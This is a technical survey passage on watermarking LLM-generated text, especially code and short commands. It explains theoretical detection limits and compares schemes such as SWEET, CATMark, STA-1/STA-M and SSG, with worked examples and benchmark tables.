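Another drawback of the scheme that reaches the limit is that its detector needs the model's probabilities, and therefore the prompt. If a detector has only the text and the key, the strings it flags can't depend on which outputs the model was likely to produce for that prompt.

Huang and colleagues proved that this can lower the detection rate by up to about 37 percentage points. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely forms and each key flags a random 1% of all strings. The chance that the key flags none of the 100 forms is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the model then has no flagged form to write. The detection rate is therefore about 63% instead of the 100% that the limit allows. Reaching a 90% detection rate requires about 230 equally likely forms instead of 90.

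The loss shrinks as the text gets longer, because the model has so many possible outputs that the key almost certainly flags some of them. The loss also hardly matters for the four-form command, since rates of 3.9% and 4% are both too low to be useful.

### How the required length grows

Longer outputs can take more forms. To calculate how long a text has to be, Huang and colleagues assume that every token is an independent draw from the same distribution, with entropy h. Real code is less regular, but the assumption shows what happens as entropy falls. For fixed error rates, the best possible watermark needs a number of tokens proportional to

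(1/h) × log(1/h)

"Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking" reports that earlier schemes, including the green list and the Gumbel watermark, need a number of tokens proportional to 1/h², where h is the entropy per token. If the entropy per token falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the best possible watermark needs 20 times as many tokens and the earlier schemes need 100 times as many.

The difference comes from the forced tokens, which a green-list detector counts even though they are green or red by chance. Over n tokens, the signal grows roughly in proportion to nh and the random variation in proportion to √n, so the signal stands out only once n reaches about 1/h².

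An ideal detector would get no noise from the forced tokens. Suppose that at every position the model has a likely token at 99% and an alternative at 1%. The hardest text to mark is the one made up entirely of likely tokens, which has probability 0.99ⁿ after n tokens. At 220 tokens that is 11%, and a detector with a false-alarm rate α of 1% can catch at most 1 percentage point of it. Every other text has a probability below 1%, so the detector could catch all of them, for an overall detection rate of 90%.

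### What the green list needs

The same kind of example shows how far the green-list watermark is from the limit. Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5), the watermark adds δ = 2 to green logits, and the model has two possible tokens at every position, coloured independently. In half of the positions, both tokens have the same colour and the watermark has no effect. In the other half, it makes the green token more likely. If a fraction 0.5 + g of all tokens is green, the expected z-score after T tokens is 2g√T, so reaching an expected z-score of 4 takes (2/g)² tokens.

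| Probabilities of the two tokens | Entropy per token | Green tokens | Tokens for an expected z of 4 | Fewest tokens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 69.0% | 110 | 14 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 60.9% | 340 | 31 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 51.7% | 13,800 | 166 |

When the expected z is 4, about half of the marked texts pass the threshold. The last column therefore gives the shortest text for which a distortion-free watermark could reach 50% detection at the same false-alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000.

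At the limit, each of the three texts needs about 14 bits of entropy in total. The green list needs 110 bits for the first text, about 160 for the second and about 1,100 for the third. It is especially inefficient when entropy is spread thinly over many nearly certain tokens, as is common in code.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a more general bound that covers any number of possible tokens. They use a measure of their own, spike entropy:

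S = Σ_k p_k / (1 + m p_k)

The constant m depends on γ and δ. It is about 0.76 when γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. With these settings, the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 times the average spike entropy, S. If the model is certain of every token, S is 0.57 and the bound is 50%, which is the share expected in unmarked text. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a large vocabulary, S is close to 1 and the bound is 88%.

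The 200-token news-like passages had an average spike entropy of 0.807, which gave a lower bound of 142 green tokens. They contained 159.5 on average, and about 128 were enough for a z of 4. In the passages that the detector missed, the model was typically repeating a memorised human text almost word for word.

The bound is conservative. For the two-token choices in the table, it guarantees only 63.8%, 55.2% and 50.6% green tokens. Someone who relied on it would expect to need about 210, 1,470 and 115,000 tokens to detect the watermark. A low value of the bound therefore doesn't prove that a text can't be watermarked.

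### Watermark potential

Kuditipudi and colleagues proved a limit of their own in terms of watermark potential (one minus the average token probability). For a distortion-free watermark on texts of m tokens, their Lemma 2.2 is

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ E[exp(−c m a(Y)) × 1{Y ∈ V_c}]

Y is the text, a(Y) is its watermark potential, and c is any positive number. V_c is the set of texts in which every token had a probability of at least exp(−c/2). The last factor is 1 for texts in V_c and 0 for all others. The right-hand side is an average over the texts the model might write, and it is close to 1 when most of those texts consist entirely of nearly certain tokens.

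Suppose a command has 30 tokens, and at each position the model has one option at 99% and another at 1%. The model picks the likely token at all 30 positions 74% of the time, and the potential of that text is 0.01. If c is set to about 0.02, V_c contains only this text, and the two error rates must sum to at least 0.735. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector therefore misses at least 72.5% of watermarked commands. Huang and colleagues' formula gives the exact figure, 73.0%.

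The lemma is less useful for texts that mix predictable and unpredictable tokens. A single unlikely token removes a text from V_c unless c is large, and a large c makes the exponential small. For a program that is predictable apart from a few invented names, the lemma may rule out very little.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also proved that their watermark succeeds on long enough texts, but the length their guarantee requires is inversely proportional to the square of the potential. If the potential halves, the guarantee requires four times as many tokens. The schemes whose required length grows with 1/h² have the same weakness.

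### The effect of temperature

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their scheme with four others, using Meta's Llama2-7B-chat and the MarkMyWords benchmark. The table gives the average number of tokens needed for detection at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Inverse transform sampling, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, puts the vocabulary in a secret order and uses a secret random number to pick a token. The binary scheme, by Christ and colleagues, writes each token as a string of bits and marks the bits.

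| Scheme | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel | Impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Inverse transform | Impossible | Mostly undetected | 434 | 222 |
| Binary | Impossible | Mostly undetected | Mostly undetected | 386 |
| Huang and colleagues | Impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

At temperature 0, the model has only one possible output, so no distortion-free watermark can work. The green list still works because adding δ can change which token ranks first, though this may break a program.

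The Gumbel watermark needs nearly ten times as many tokens at temperature 0.3 as at temperature 1. Huang and colleagues' scheme needs four times as many, which is consistent with its slower growth rate. The comparison favours their scheme because its detector could use the model's probabilities and the others could not. They present the comparison as evidence of a gap between existing schemes and the limit, not as a recommendation. Even so, an average of 60.5 tokens at temperature 0.3 is longer than a typical shell command, and a 2% false-alarm rate is high for accusing someone.

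### Undetectable watermarks

Distortion-free watermarks preserve the model's probabilities for a single answer. Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even by sending many prompts of its choice. The provider can still detect the watermark with the key.

Their simplest scheme works on complete answers.

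1. The model writes an answer, and the software computes its surprisal.
2. If the surprisal is at most 6λ bits, the software returns the answer unmarked. The number λ is the security parameter, which determines how much work an attacker would have to do.
3. Otherwise, the software keeps generating answers until it finds one that is above the threshold and whose keyed hash consists of b zeros.

The detector computes the hash and flags the text if it gets b zeros. It flags an unmarked text with probability 2^(−b). For b = 7, the false-alarm rate is 0.8%, and the provider has to generate about 129 answers for each one it marks. With λ = 128, a common choice in cryptography, the threshold is 768 bits. At the 0.3 bits per token assumed in the previous section, an answer would need about 2,560 tokens to reach that threshold.

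The main scheme avoids the repeated generation. The model writes the opening of its answer with ordinary randomness until the surprisal reaches λ bits. The software then uses this opening and the key to produce the random numbers for the rest. Every answer with a new opening gets new numbers, so the answers show no common pattern. The detector tries each possible opening and checks whether the remaining text fits the resulting numbers. Detection in a text of L bits requires surprisal proportional to λ√L, with the square root arising because every bit adds noise to the score, even when the model had no choice about it.

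Christ and colleagues also proved that an undetectable watermark has to leave low-surprisal outputs unmarked. If a scheme marks outputs with up to t bits of surprisal, a user can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. At most 2^t outputs have so little surprisal, so the user can repeat one prompt, count how often each output appears and compare the counts with those of the original model. This is impractical for an essay with hundreds of bits of surprisal, but for a command with 6 bits, there are at most 64 such outputs, and a script could collect the counts in an afternoon.

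A customer of a commercial model usually has no unmarked copy to compare it with, so a provider might accept a mark that fails this test. The provider could then mark short commands, but only up to the detection limit for a single output.

### One bit per token

The schemes of Christ and colleagues need long stretches of unedited text. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) removes this requirement. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some bits change. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded messages, called codewords, also look random to anyone without the key. For each answer, the generator uses the bits of a fresh codeword in place of ordinary random bits. The detector reads an approximate copy of the codeword from the text and tries to decode it. It can treat a forced token, like an edited one, as a possible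 error for the code to correct.

However, the code fails if too many tokens are forced. According to *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026), earlier watermarks of this kind needed a fixed share of tokens to have a surprisal on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Mazor and colleagues lowered the required surprisal to one bit, which a token meets if the model gave it a probability of at most 50%.

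One method assigns each token in the vocabulary a secret bit. At each position, the software draws two candidates from the model's next-token distribution. If their bits differ, it writes the candidate whose bit matches the next bit of the codeword. Otherwise, it picks one at random. Because the codeword looks random, each candidate has an even chance and the model's probabilities stay the same.

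When two tokens are equally likely, the candidates differ half of the time, and their secret bits differ in half of those cases. The software can therefore steer a quarter of these positions to match the codeword. The rest match by chance half of the time, so 5/8 of these positions match in total. If a share d of all tokens has at least one bit of surprisal, at least about 1/2 + d/8 of the text matches the codeword.

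Mazor and colleagues proved that this small excess is enough for an undetectable watermark that survives when almost half of the tokens are randomly replaced. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, a standard assumption in cryptography. They also extended the result to random deletions, but this requires either an extra assumption about how the errors are distributed or a type of code that nobody has yet constructed.

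This is an advance for long outputs with modest entropy, but it does not help with a short command because the guarantee requires a stretch of text as long as n codewords, where n is the security parameter. If n is 128 and a codeword has only 100 tokens (an invented figure), that is 12,800 tokens.

The signal is also weak in predictable text. If one token in ten has one bit of surprisal, the guaranteed match rate is 51.25%. At that rate, even a detector that already knew the codeword would need 25,600 tokens to reach an expected z of 4. A 30-token command would have three such tokens. If each is an even choice between two options and the rest are forced, the command has eight possible forms. Unless the detector can pool this command with others, it can detect the watermark at most 8% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and at most 0.0008% of the time at a false-alarm rate of one in a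 million.

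## Marking only the tokens the model is unsure of

A provider can make the green-list watermark easier to detect by increasing δ, the bonus for green tokens. In code, the bonus also affects tokens that have to be right. Suppose a stretch of a program has 30 positions, each with a likely token at 99% and an alternative at 1%. Half the vocabulary is green, and the two tokens get their colours independently. Without a watermark, the model writes at least one of the unlikely tokens 26% of the time. This rises to 50% with δ = 2 and 95% with δ = 4. Raising δ from 2 to 4 increases the share of green tokens at these positions only from 51.7% to 58.9%. Not every unlikely token is a bug, but a single bug can break the program.

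Lee and colleagues show a watermark breaking a program in a HumanEval problem. After `return`, the model's most likely next token was `sum`, which also appears in the human solution. The key had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed. A weaker watermark causes fewer such errors but is harder to detect. On the data-science problems of DS-1000, StarCoder had a pass@1 of 26.3% without a watermark. With a weak green-list watermark, pass@1 was 23.9%, but the detector found only 15.2% of the marked programs. A strong one raised detection to 79.3% but cut pass@1 to 8.6%.

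Forced tokens can also cause false alarms. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `import numpy as`, which Python programmers almost always follow with `np`. If the key makes `np` green after `as`, human-written programs that contain this line gain a green token. One such token hardly matters, but a program with many stock phrases could contain several.

### SWEET

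Lee and colleagues' scheme, SWEET (Selective Watermarking via Entropy Thresholding), leaves the forced tokens unmarked by adding one entropy test to the green-list procedure.

1. At each step, the software computes the entropy of the model's next-token distribution.
2. If the entropy is above a threshold τ, the software draws up a green list from the key and the previous token, adds δ to the green logits and samples from the changed distribution.
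3. Otherwise, it samples from the original distribution.

The detector runs the text through the model to recompute the entropies and ignores every token at or below the threshold. It then calculates the usual green-list z-score from the remaining tokens.

The token `np` therefore keeps its original probability whatever its colour, and it doesn't count as evidence for or against human authorship. SWEET is not distortion-free, because it still changes token probabilities where entropy is above the threshold, and some of those uncertain tokens determine whether a program works. Its detector needs the model as well as the key. In the main tests it also used the original prompt, which someone checking a file found online would rarely have.

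### Why counting fewer tokens can help

Suppose a marked program has 200 tokens and γ is 0.5. More than one token was plausible at 50 positions, and 40 of the tokens chosen there are green. The other 150 tokens were forced, and 75 of them are green by chance.

| Tokens counted | Number | Green | Expected by chance | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 115 | 100 | 2.1 |
| The 50 with a real choice | 50 | 40 | 25 | 4.2 |
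| Only the 10 most uncertain | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2.5 |

The first two rows have the same excess of 15 green tokens. The forced tokens add nothing to the excess, but they double the standard deviation from 3.5 to 7.1, which halves the z-score. Without them, the z-score exceeds the usual threshold of 4.

In the last row, τ is too high, so the software marks only the ten most uncertain positions and loses the signal from the other 40. Even if all ten tokens were green, the z-score would be only 3.2.

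Counting so few tokens also makes the bell-curve approximation less reliable. With γ = 0.25, six green tokens out of six give a z-score of 4.2. Unmarked text reaches that score by chance once in 4,096 times, about eight times the false-alarm rate that the approximation gives for a threshold of 4.

Lee and colleagues proved a condition under which the threshold helps. It uses the spike entropy from Kirchenbauer and colleagues' bound on green tokens. Let S̄ be the average spike entropy of all tokens and S̄_h the average for those above the threshold. The z-score that the bound guarantees goes up if the share of dropped tokens is at most

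1 − ((βS̄ − 1) / (βS̄_h − 1))²

where β = e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ), or about 1.76 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The quantity βS − 1 measures how much signal a token with spike entropy S is guaranteed to add, and for a completely forced token it is exactly zero. If all the dropped tokens are completely forced, the condition always holds. Keeping a quarter of the tokens then doubles the guaranteed z-score, as in the example.

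The condition can fail when the dropped tokens have some signal. Dropping half of a text helps only if the average dropped token has less than about 41% of the signal of the average kept one. The theorem compares guaranteed minimum z-scores, and the actual scores can be much higher, so it explains why a moderate threshold should help but does not predict the best one.

### The first tests

Lee and colleagues tested SWEET in 2023 with StarCoder at a temperature of 0.2. The table gives pass@1 and, after the slash, the detection rate at a false-alarm rate just below 5%. For the green list and SWEET, it shows the settings with the best detection among those that lowered pass@1 by about a tenth or less of its unmarked value. EXP-edit is the edit-tolerant version of the Gumbel watermark.

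| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 33.4% / – | 37.8% / – | 26.3% / – |
| Green list | 29.6% / 40.2% | 34.5% / 17.8% | 23.9% / 15.2% |
| SWEET | 32.6% / 83.5% | 33.8% / 59.0% | 23.7% / 38.4% |
| EXP-edit, temperature 0.2 | 33.6% / 8.5% | 37.5% / 4.4% | 26.2% / 6.6% |
| EXP-edit, temperature 1 | 19.3% / 42.7% | 22.7% / 33.0% | 12.7% / 37.8% |

On HumanEval, SWEET more than doubled the green list's detection rate and broke fewer programs. On the other two sets, pass rates were similar, but SWEET detected two to three times as many marked programs. It still missed more than 60% of the marked programs on DS-1000.

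SWEET had an advantage in this comparison because the experimenters could choose among four thresholds for it, in addition to the values of γ and δ they tried for both schemes. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because SWEET still had better combinations of pass@1 and AUROC when they fixed the threshold at any one of the four values.

The results outside Python were mixed. In C++, SWEET's detection rate was 81.7%, compared with 60.4% for the green list. In Java, SWEET's rate was 45.7% and the green list's was 51.8%, although SWEET's programs passed slightly more often. With Llama 2, a general-purpose model, SWEET detected 61.6% of HumanEval solutions and the green list detected 40.2%, at nearly equal pass rates.

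A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags one human-written program in 20. HumanEval has only 164 human solutions, so 5% is about eight programs, and the set is far too small to measure a rate of one in 1,000. SWEET's detection performance also depended on program length. Its AUROC on HumanEval and MBPP reached 1.0 for programs longer than 70 tokens, but the model's answers averaged only 59 tokens on HumanEval and 49 on MBPP.

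More recent tests also show low detection rates when the false-alarm limit is stricter. In *SSG* (2026), Gu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval and, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, detected 29.3% of programs watermarked with SWEET and 22.0% of those watermarked with the green list. In *Signature filtering* (2026), Hong, Chen and Yu tested four schemes, including SWEET, and reported detection rates of 8% to 31% in weak-signal and low-entropy settings before applying their own filter.

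### Why the distortion-free scheme did badly

At low temperature, EXP-edit left the pass rate almost unchanged, but on MBPP and DS-1000 its detection rate was about what random flagging would give. Hong and colleagues explain that a low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, while the keyed random numbers in the Gumbel recipe stay the same size. At temperature 1, those numbers overcome a gap of 4.6 between two tokens 1% of the time. At 0.2, the gap becomes 23 and they overcome it about once in ten billion times, so the key has practically no influence on the text.

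Raising the temperature to 1 gave the key more influence. EXP-edit's detection rate on DS-1000 came within a point of SWEET's, but its pass@1 was only about half of SWEET's. Unmarked StarCoder also scored 12.7% on DS-1000 at that temperature, so the watermark did not cause the low score. With Llama 2, the higher temperature likewise raised EXP-edit's detection rate from 11.0% to 56.1% and lowered its pass@1 from 17.1% to 7.1%.

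SWEET avoids this trade-off by keeping the temperature low, which is good for the code. In exchange, it distorts the model's choices at the positions where an error is less likely to do serious damage.

### Choosing the threshold

Lee and colleagues found that, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, raising the threshold brought pass@1 closer to the unmarked rate. AUROC rose and then fell, with the best results at thresholds between about 0.3 and 0.9.

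They also describe a cheaper way to find a starting value. They ran StarCoder once over Python code from a public collection called CodeSearchNet. For every position they recorded the entropy and the chance of a green token, averaged over 500 random green lists. For texts of a given length, the z-score is proportional to

√(share of tokens above τ) × (share of those that are green − γ)

In the 200-token example, this is 0.075 when every token counts, 0.15 when only the 50 tokens with a real choice count, and 0.09 when only the top ten count. On CodeSearchNet, the estimate was highest at a threshold of 0.82 to 0.87.

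The paper does not give the base of the logarithm in these entropies. If it is the natural logarithm, as in most machine-learning software, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.82 leaves it unmarked. The earlier invented example of choosing a variable name, with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, has an entropy of 0.94 and is marked. A threshold of 1.2 leaves both unmarked. A high threshold therefore restricts the mark to positions with several good candidates. Many of these positions hold names, and anyone can rename a variable. When Lee and colleagues renamed all the variables in a set of marked MBPP programs, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8.

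*Invisible Entropy* replaces the fixed threshold with one chosen separately for each answer by a search called the Threshold Navigator. The search starts at a high threshold, such as 1.5, and lowers it in steps of 0.3. When a step marks a larger share of the text but yields fewer green tokens, the search stops and returns to the previous threshold. The number of green tokens can fall only if the model writes a new answer for each threshold, because lowering the threshold on a fixed text never removes a token from the count.

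The paper's worked case shows why such answers are hard to compare. The search chose 0.6 over 0.3 because the answer at 0.6 had 3.57 times as many green tokens and a slightly smaller share of marked tokens. The program at 0.6 was also correct, and the detector found its mark. But since the shares were almost equal, most of the difference in green tokens came from length. The model wrote a comment above nearly every step at 0.6 and no comments at 0.3. The case is therefore better evidence of how comments help a watermark than of how the threshold affects it.

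The paper also argues that the threshold cannot affect the false-alarm rate, because the z-score already accounts for the number of tokens counted. Hong and colleagues note that this holds only if the choice of tokens does not depend on their colours. A threshold fixed in advance meets this condition. The Threshold Navigator counts green tokens as it searches, so a detector that used it to pick a threshold would need a separate check of its false-alarm rate.

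Another option is to train a small network to decide which tokens to mark. The selector in *Learning to Watermark* (2025) uses the meaning of the text as well as the entropy. It left tokens with entropy below 1 unmarked and marked those above 4. Between 1.5 and 3.5, it could mark one token and skip another with the same entropy.

### Answers that mix prose and code

A chatbot's answer to a programming question often contains an explanation, code and code comments. *CATMARK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that one entropy threshold cannot suit all three. A low threshold changes too many tokens in the code, and a high one skips prose that could safely be watermarked.

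Their scheme, CATMark, sorts tokens into categories while the model writes and gives each category its own threshold.

1. The software compares the current next-token distribution with a typical one for each existing category. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
2. If the closest category is within a set distance, the token joins it. Otherwise, the token starts a new category.
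3. The software marks the first five tokens of a category regardless of their entropy. After that, it sets the threshold so that a share e^(−μ) of the category's past entropies lies at or below it, where μ is their average.

The third step leaves about 90% of tokens unmarked in a category with an average entropy of 0.1, but only 22% in one with an average of 1.5, without anyone having to label which parts are code.

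Because the detector does not have the categories, it applies the same formula once to the entropies of the whole text and gives each token above the resulting threshold a weight equal to its entropy. It may therefore count some tokens that the generator left unmarked and skip some that the generator marked. The weighting comes from EWD, an earlier method that marks every token and gives higher-entropy ones more weight at detection.

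Zhang and colleagues tested the methods with two 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one specialised for code. They asked the models to comment their HumanEval and MBPP solutions so that each answer contained both prose and code. StackEval consists of questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model judged whether the answers were acceptable. The second figure in each cell is again the detection rate at a false-alarm rate below 5%.

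| Method | HumanEval, pass@1 | MBPP, pass@1 | StackEval, acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 74.4% / 21.3% | 50.5% / 10.4% | 90.8% / 85.2% |
| SWEET, threshold 0.6 | 81.1% / 67.7% | 50.9% / 65.8% | 92.4% / 99.4% |
| SWEET, threshold 1.2 | 82.3% / 43.9% | 51.5% / 33.4% | 92.4% / 93.0% |
| EWD | 74.6% / 81.7% | 50.5% / 64.4% | 91.2% / 99.8% |
| CATMark | 82.3% / 82.9% | 51.6% / 67.2% | 97.5% / 100% |

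The two SWEET rows give the argument some support. Lowering the threshold from 1.2 to 0.6 reduced pass@1 on HumanEval by about a point but did not reduce acceptable answers on StackEval. But the lower threshold had the better detection rate on all three sets, so a provider limited to one value could choose 0.6 and lose little quality.

CATMark matched the pass rates of SWEET at its higher threshold and had about twice SWEET's detection rate on the two code sets. Most of CATMark's detection rate probably comes from the weighting, since EWD's rate on HumanEval was only 1.2 points lower. CATMark's main advantage over EWD is that it damages less code. The comparison doesn't include an unmarked model, but a version of CATMark whose mark the detector never found scored 81.4% on HumanEval and 51.8% on MBPP, which suggests that CATMark's pass rates are close to the unmarked ones.

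Zhang and colleagues also support dropping low-entropy tokens with a theorem that removing a token raises the guaranteed z-score if its spike entropy is below γ + (1 − γ)e^(−δ). With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, that limit is 0.57. Under Kirchenbauer and colleagues' definition, the limit equals the spike entropy of a completely forced token, which is the lowest possible, so no token can fall below it. The theorem therefore adds little, and the case for CATMark depends on the measurements.

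The extra work slowed generation to 33.1 tokens per second, compared with SWEET's 35.1. The paper also warns that an attacker could add redundant text to inflate the entropy. For short outputs, the rule about the first five tokens is a greater concern. If the categories start empty for each answer and a 20-token shell command falls into four categories of five tokens, CATMark marks the whole command, including the forced tokens, as the ordinary green list would.

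## Getting more signal from each uncertain token

SWEET and its successors choose which tokens to mark, but at those positions they still colour the vocabulary at random and add a fixed bonus to the green tokens. In a choice between two tokens, the bonus has no effect half the time. Otherwise it pushes the model towards one of them, even if only the other works. Some newer schemes change this step to get a stronger signal from the same limited choice of tokens, or to do less harm to the output.

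### STA-1: drawing a second time

*Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) keeps the green list but drops the bonus. Its scheme, STA-1 (Sampling One Then Accepting), generates each token as follows:

1. The software draws up a green and a red list in the usual way.
2. It draws a candidate from the model's original distribution.
3. If the candidate is green, the software writes it.
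4. If the candidate is red, the software draws again from the same distribution and writes the second candidate, whatever its colour.

The text ends up with extra green tokens because a green token may replace a red candidate, while a green candidate always stays. The second draw takes hardly any time because the model doesn't have to run again.

STA-1 is unbiased, or distortion-free. To see why, fix the two lists and let R be the total probability of the red tokens. STA-1 can write token j on the first draw, if j is green, or on the second draw, which happens with probability R. The probability of writing j is therefore

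p_j × (1[j is green] + R)

where the first term in the brackets is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Over all keys, token j is green with probability γ, so that term averages γ. Every token is red with probability 1 − γ, so R averages 1 − γ. The brackets average 1, which leaves p_j.

As with the Gumbel watermark, this holds for one token at a time, and repeated contexts can still distort a whole program. Mao and colleagues mention keeping a history of past contexts as a possible remedy.

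### Unbiased schemes can still be risky

A provider normally uses one key, and that key can still produce a bad answer even if the average over all keys is good. Mao and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2. A is the right choice, like "dog" at the end of the sentence about the quick brown fox, and B is a mistake. Two unbiased watermarks can both produce B 20% of the time on average over all keys. One always produces A under 80% of keys and always produces B under the other 20%, so some keys guarantee the mistake. The other produces A 90% of the time under half of the keys and 70% of the time under the other half, so no key guarantees the mistake.

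Like the first watermark, the Gumbel watermark produces the same mistake again when a user repeats the prompt. With the second watermark, another attempt will probably succeed.

Mao and colleagues measure this risk by how much the probability of the most likely token varies from key to key. Suppose that token has a probability of 80%, many other tokens share the rest evenly, and γ is 0.5. STA-1 changes the 80% to either 88% or 72%, depending on the token's colour. DiPmark, another unbiased scheme, lines up the tokens in a secret order, removes the probability at one end of the line and doubles it at the other. The 80% then becomes anything from 60% to 100%. Inverse transform sampling makes it either 0% or 100%. The standard deviations are 8 percentage points for STA-1, about 12 for DiPmark and 40 for inverse transform sampling.

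The paper proves that STA-1 has the lowest variance of the three whenever one token dominates in this way. But its lead over DiPmark is small for nearly forced tokens, with standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.58 points at 99%. Lower variance means that mistakes are less concentrated under particular keys. It doesn't reduce the average number of mistakes, because all three schemes produce the unlikely tokens equally often on average.

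To test this on code, Mao and colleagues generated ten answers to each HumanEval problem with ten different keys. Among problems with at least one correct answer, STA-1 averaged more than 3.1 correct answers out of ten, and the other unbiased schemes averaged fewer than 2.9. They take this as evidence of lower risk, but the average also rises when a scheme solves fewer different problems. The pass rates in the same paper imply an average of about 2.6 for the unmarked model and 2.8 to 3.0 for the unbiased watermarks. The unmarked model would therefore be the riskiest by this measure, so the theorem supports the claim better than the experiment does.

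### What STA-1 gives up in signal

The strength of the STA-1 signal depends on the Gini index of the next-token distribution:

Gini = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)

This is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give different tokens. It is 0 for a forced token and 0.5 for an even choice between two. Mao and colleagues proved that a text of T tokens with an average Gini index of at least Gini\* has an expected number of green tokens of at least

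γT + γ(1 − γ) T × Gini\*

The first term is the number expected in unmarked text, so the second is the signal. The bound is exact if the software colours every token independently. With γ = 0.5, reaching an expected z-score of 4 then takes (8/Gini)² tokens. That is 256 tokens if each choice is between two equally likely tokens, and about 163,000 if the probabilities are 99% and 1%, which give a Gini index of 0.0198. A green list with δ = 2 needs 110 tokens in the first case and 13,800 in the second.

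The green list gets its stronger signal by changing the probabilities more. Suppose the 99% token is red and the 1% token is green. STA-1 raises the unlikely token to 2%, while the green list raises it to 7%. STA-1 offsets that increase when the colours are swapped, but the green list does not, so on average over keys the green list writes the unlikely token more often than the model would have done. For code, STA-1 is therefore safer, but its watermark is harder to detect.

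The paper also bounds the miss rate, which the expected z-score alone does not determine. For 1,024 tokens, each an even choice between two candidates, the expected z-score is 8, and a threshold of 4 misses at most 5.5% of watermarked texts.

### STA-M: more draws where the model is unsure

STA-M strengthens the signal by giving up unbiasedness at uncertain positions. If the entropy is at or below a threshold τ, it uses STA-1. Above τ, it draws up to M tokens and keeps the first green one. If all M are red, it draws once more and accepts the result.

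With M = 16, this almost bans red tokens where the next token is uncertain. If green tokens hold half of the probability, all 17 draws come up red about once in 131,000 times. The paper shows the resulting bias with four candidate tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12. When two of the four are green, STA-16 picks the most likely token 39% of the time, averaged over keys, instead of 50%.

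Like SWEET, STA-M avoids strong changes to nearly forced tokens. But its detector counts every token, so it doesn't need the model. The forced tokens still add noise to the z-score.

Mao and colleagues tested the schemes on HumanEval with CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, an open code model from Meta. In the table, pass@10 is the share of problems for which at least one of ten answers is correct. The last two columns give the AUROC when the detector flags texts above a z-score of 2 or 2.5. STA-4 and STA-16 are STA-M with M = 4 and M = 16.

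| Scheme | pass@1 | pass@10 | AUROC, z = 2 | AUROC, z = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 13.8% | 53.7% | 0.494 | 0.497 |
| STA-1 | 14.7% | 49.4% | 0.677 | 0.651 |
| STA-4 | 13.5% | 50.0% | 0.685 | 0.679 |
| STA-16 | 14.0% | 47.6% | 0.764 | 0.717 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 13.5% | 41.5% | 0.643 | 0.627 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 9.8% | 37.2% | 0.775 | 0.785 |

These AUROC values depend on the threshold because they are calculated from the detector's yes-or-no verdicts. An AUROC of 0.677 calculated this way means the detection rate is about 35 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. For STA-16 and the stronger green list at z = 2, the differences are 53 and 55 points, respectively.

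STA-16 therefore nearly matches the stronger green list at that threshold and solves far more problems. At z = 2.5, however, its AUROC drops to 0.717, while the green list's rises slightly. Even 2.5 is a low threshold for accusing anyone, since about 0.6% of unmarked texts would exceed it if their scores followed a normal distribution. Mao and colleagues also chose the entropy threshold of 1.95 after trying different values on HumanEval itself, which may favour STA-M. The small differences in pass@1 mean little with only 164 problems, and a watermark can't be expected to improve the model's code.

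### SSG: putting rival tokens on opposite sides

If the most likely tokens all end up on the same side of a random split, the bonus can't move any probability between them. For the top m tokens, this happens with probability 2^(1−m) at γ = 0.5, which is half of the time for two tokens, a quarter for three and an eighth for four. In code, two or three tokens often have nearly all the probability, so a random split adds little signal at many of the few positions where more than one token is likely.

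SSG (Sort-then-Split by Groups), the 2026 scheme by Gu and colleagues, prevents this in four steps.

1. The software sorts the tokens by probability.
2. It pairs the first token with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.
3. For each pair, a hash of the key, the preceding token and the pair itself decides which of the two is green. The other one is red.
4. The software adds δ to the green logits and samples as usual.

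Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A random split could make all of them green or all of them red. SSG makes one of the first two and one of the last two green, so the green tokens always have between 40% and 60% of the probability. In general, if p₁ is the probability of the most likely token, the green tokens have between (1 − p₁)/2 and (1 + p₁)/2. When p₁ is 99%, that range runs from 0.5% to 99.5%, so even SSG gets little signal from a nearly forced token.

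When the choice is between two tokens, they now always have different colours. This doubles the average excess of green tokens, so the text can be a quarter as long for the same expected z-score. The table gives the number of tokens needed for an expected z-score of 4, with γ = 0.5 and, for the green list, δ = 2.

| Probabilities of the two tokens | STA-1 | Green list | Green list with SSG |
|---|---|---|---|
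| 0.5 and 0.5 | 256 | 110 | 28 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1,980 | 340 | 84 |
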